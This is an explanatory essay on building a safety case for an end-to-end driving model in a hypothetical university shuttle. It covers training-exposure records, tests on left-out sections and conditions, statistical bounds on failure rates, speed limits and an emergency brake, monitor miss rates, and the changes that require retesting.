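Suppose a university wants an electric shuttle to carry passengers around a 3 km loop at up to 20 km/h. An end-to-end model steers it, and the supplier has trained the model on recordings from many towns and 300 laps of the loop. At first an attendant rides along who can take over. The supplier argues that the model knows the campus, so the attendant can leave. (In the EU, the driverless version would probably come under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles.)

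A better argument for the same shuttle would be:

1. The supplier has recorded what the model trained on, by place and condition.
2. The current version has passed closed-loop tests on the loop, and tests on left-out places and conditions show how much it depends on familiarity.
3. The shuttle runs only in conditions that it has passed tests in.
4. Staff and a monitor look for changes, and the supplier has measured how many the monitor misses.
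5. After certain changes, the claim lapses until the supplier has repeated the relevant tests.
6. The remaining risk is therefore below an agreed limit until the next such change.

The record of exposure might look like this, with the number of laps in each combination of weather and light:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 140 | 40 | 50 |
| Rain | 45 | 10 | 8 |
| Fog | 5 | 0 | 0 |
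| Snow | 2 | 0 | 0 |

From these data, the supplier could truthfully say that the model has seen the whole loop in all four kinds of weather and all three kinds of light. But the table shows that this is weak evidence of how the model would drive on a snowy evening. The table should also include dates, since 140 dry laps from one week in June would all show the same leaves, parked bicycles and empty lecture halls.

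To measure how much the model depends on familiar places, the supplier divides the loop into 40 sections and trains four more versions of the model. Each is trained without the recordings of a different ten sections, then drives those ten with the attendant on board. The full version, trained on all 40 sections, drives the whole loop in similar conditions. Suppose the full version needs one intervention per 10,000 passes through a section, and the other versions need 12 on the sections left out of their training. Chance differences in training can be large, so the supplier should train each version several times before trusting this comparison.

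If the difference holds up, much of the shuttle's good performance depends on having trained on the loop. After a section changes, the supplier should no longer rely on the rate of one in 10,000. Twelve in 10,000 would be a more cautious estimate, but even that could be too low, because a version that has never trained on a section has to rely on current sensor input, whereas the full version may follow the old layout it learned in training. So the supplier also needs to test the shuttle on a changed loop. On a Sunday, staff could close a lane, put out cones without a warning sign, or block the whole road. The supplier can also test conditions by leaving them out of training, for instance by training a version without the eight laps on rainy nights and then driving it on a rainy night.

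Ten thousand passes are only 250 laps, or 750 km, so a record of one intervention in that distance does not justify removing the attendant. A year of service might add 30,000 km. Even if no failures occurred in that distance, the upper bound on the failure rate under the rule of three would be one per 10,000 km, or about three a year. The supplier therefore also has to limit the harm a failure could cause.

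The speed limit contributes most to this. At 20 km/h, with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops within about 8 metres. At 30 km/h it would need almost 16. A separate emergency brake could use a laser sensor and simple fixed rules to stop for any solid object in the shuttle's path. It would not depend on what the driving model has seen, and engineers could test it by conventional methods. The university also suspends the service in fog and snow, because it has too few recorded laps and no tests in those conditions. It measures visibility with an instrument on a roof, so this decision doesn't depend on the shuttle's cameras.

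The monitor then has to detect what these limits don't exclude. To test this, the supplier stages 100 unfamiliar situations that nobody used to develop the monitor, and counts an alarm only if the shuttle can still stop in time. Suppose the monitor misses four, a measured miss rate of 4%. With so few tests, the true rate could be as high as about 9% (the 95% upper bound). If every 500 km the shuttle meets a situation that the model can't handle, that makes 60 a year, and the monitor would miss two to five of them. The supplier has to show that the emergency brake or the low speed makes those cases acceptable. It also has to count false alarms during ordinary service, because staff who have to restart the shuttle 50 times an hour will soon ask for a less sensitive monitor.

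Finally, the safety case lists the changes that cancel parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or a new layout | Tests on the affected section | The attendant returns until the shuttle passes new tests there |
| A moved or replaced sensor | All driving and monitor tests | The supplier repeats them with the new setup |
| A retrained model | All tests of the old version | The supplier repeats the full set, including left-out places |
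| A new alarm threshold | The monitor's misses and false alarms | The supplier repeats the staged situations |
| The start of term or a large event | Assumptions about how many people are on the road | The attendant returns for the first days |
| More alarms or interventions than in testing | The assumption that nothing important has changed | The university suspends the service until it knows the cause |

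Suppliers are most likely to resist the entry for retrained models, since frequent updates are a selling point of learned systems. But the entry agrees with the UN forum's position, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), that AI software updates should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A supplier could make retesting cheaper by automating the simulated tests and keeping a standard set of staged situations for the real loop. It should regularly replace some of these situations, because after several updates the developers, and possibly the model, will have learned what the test contains.
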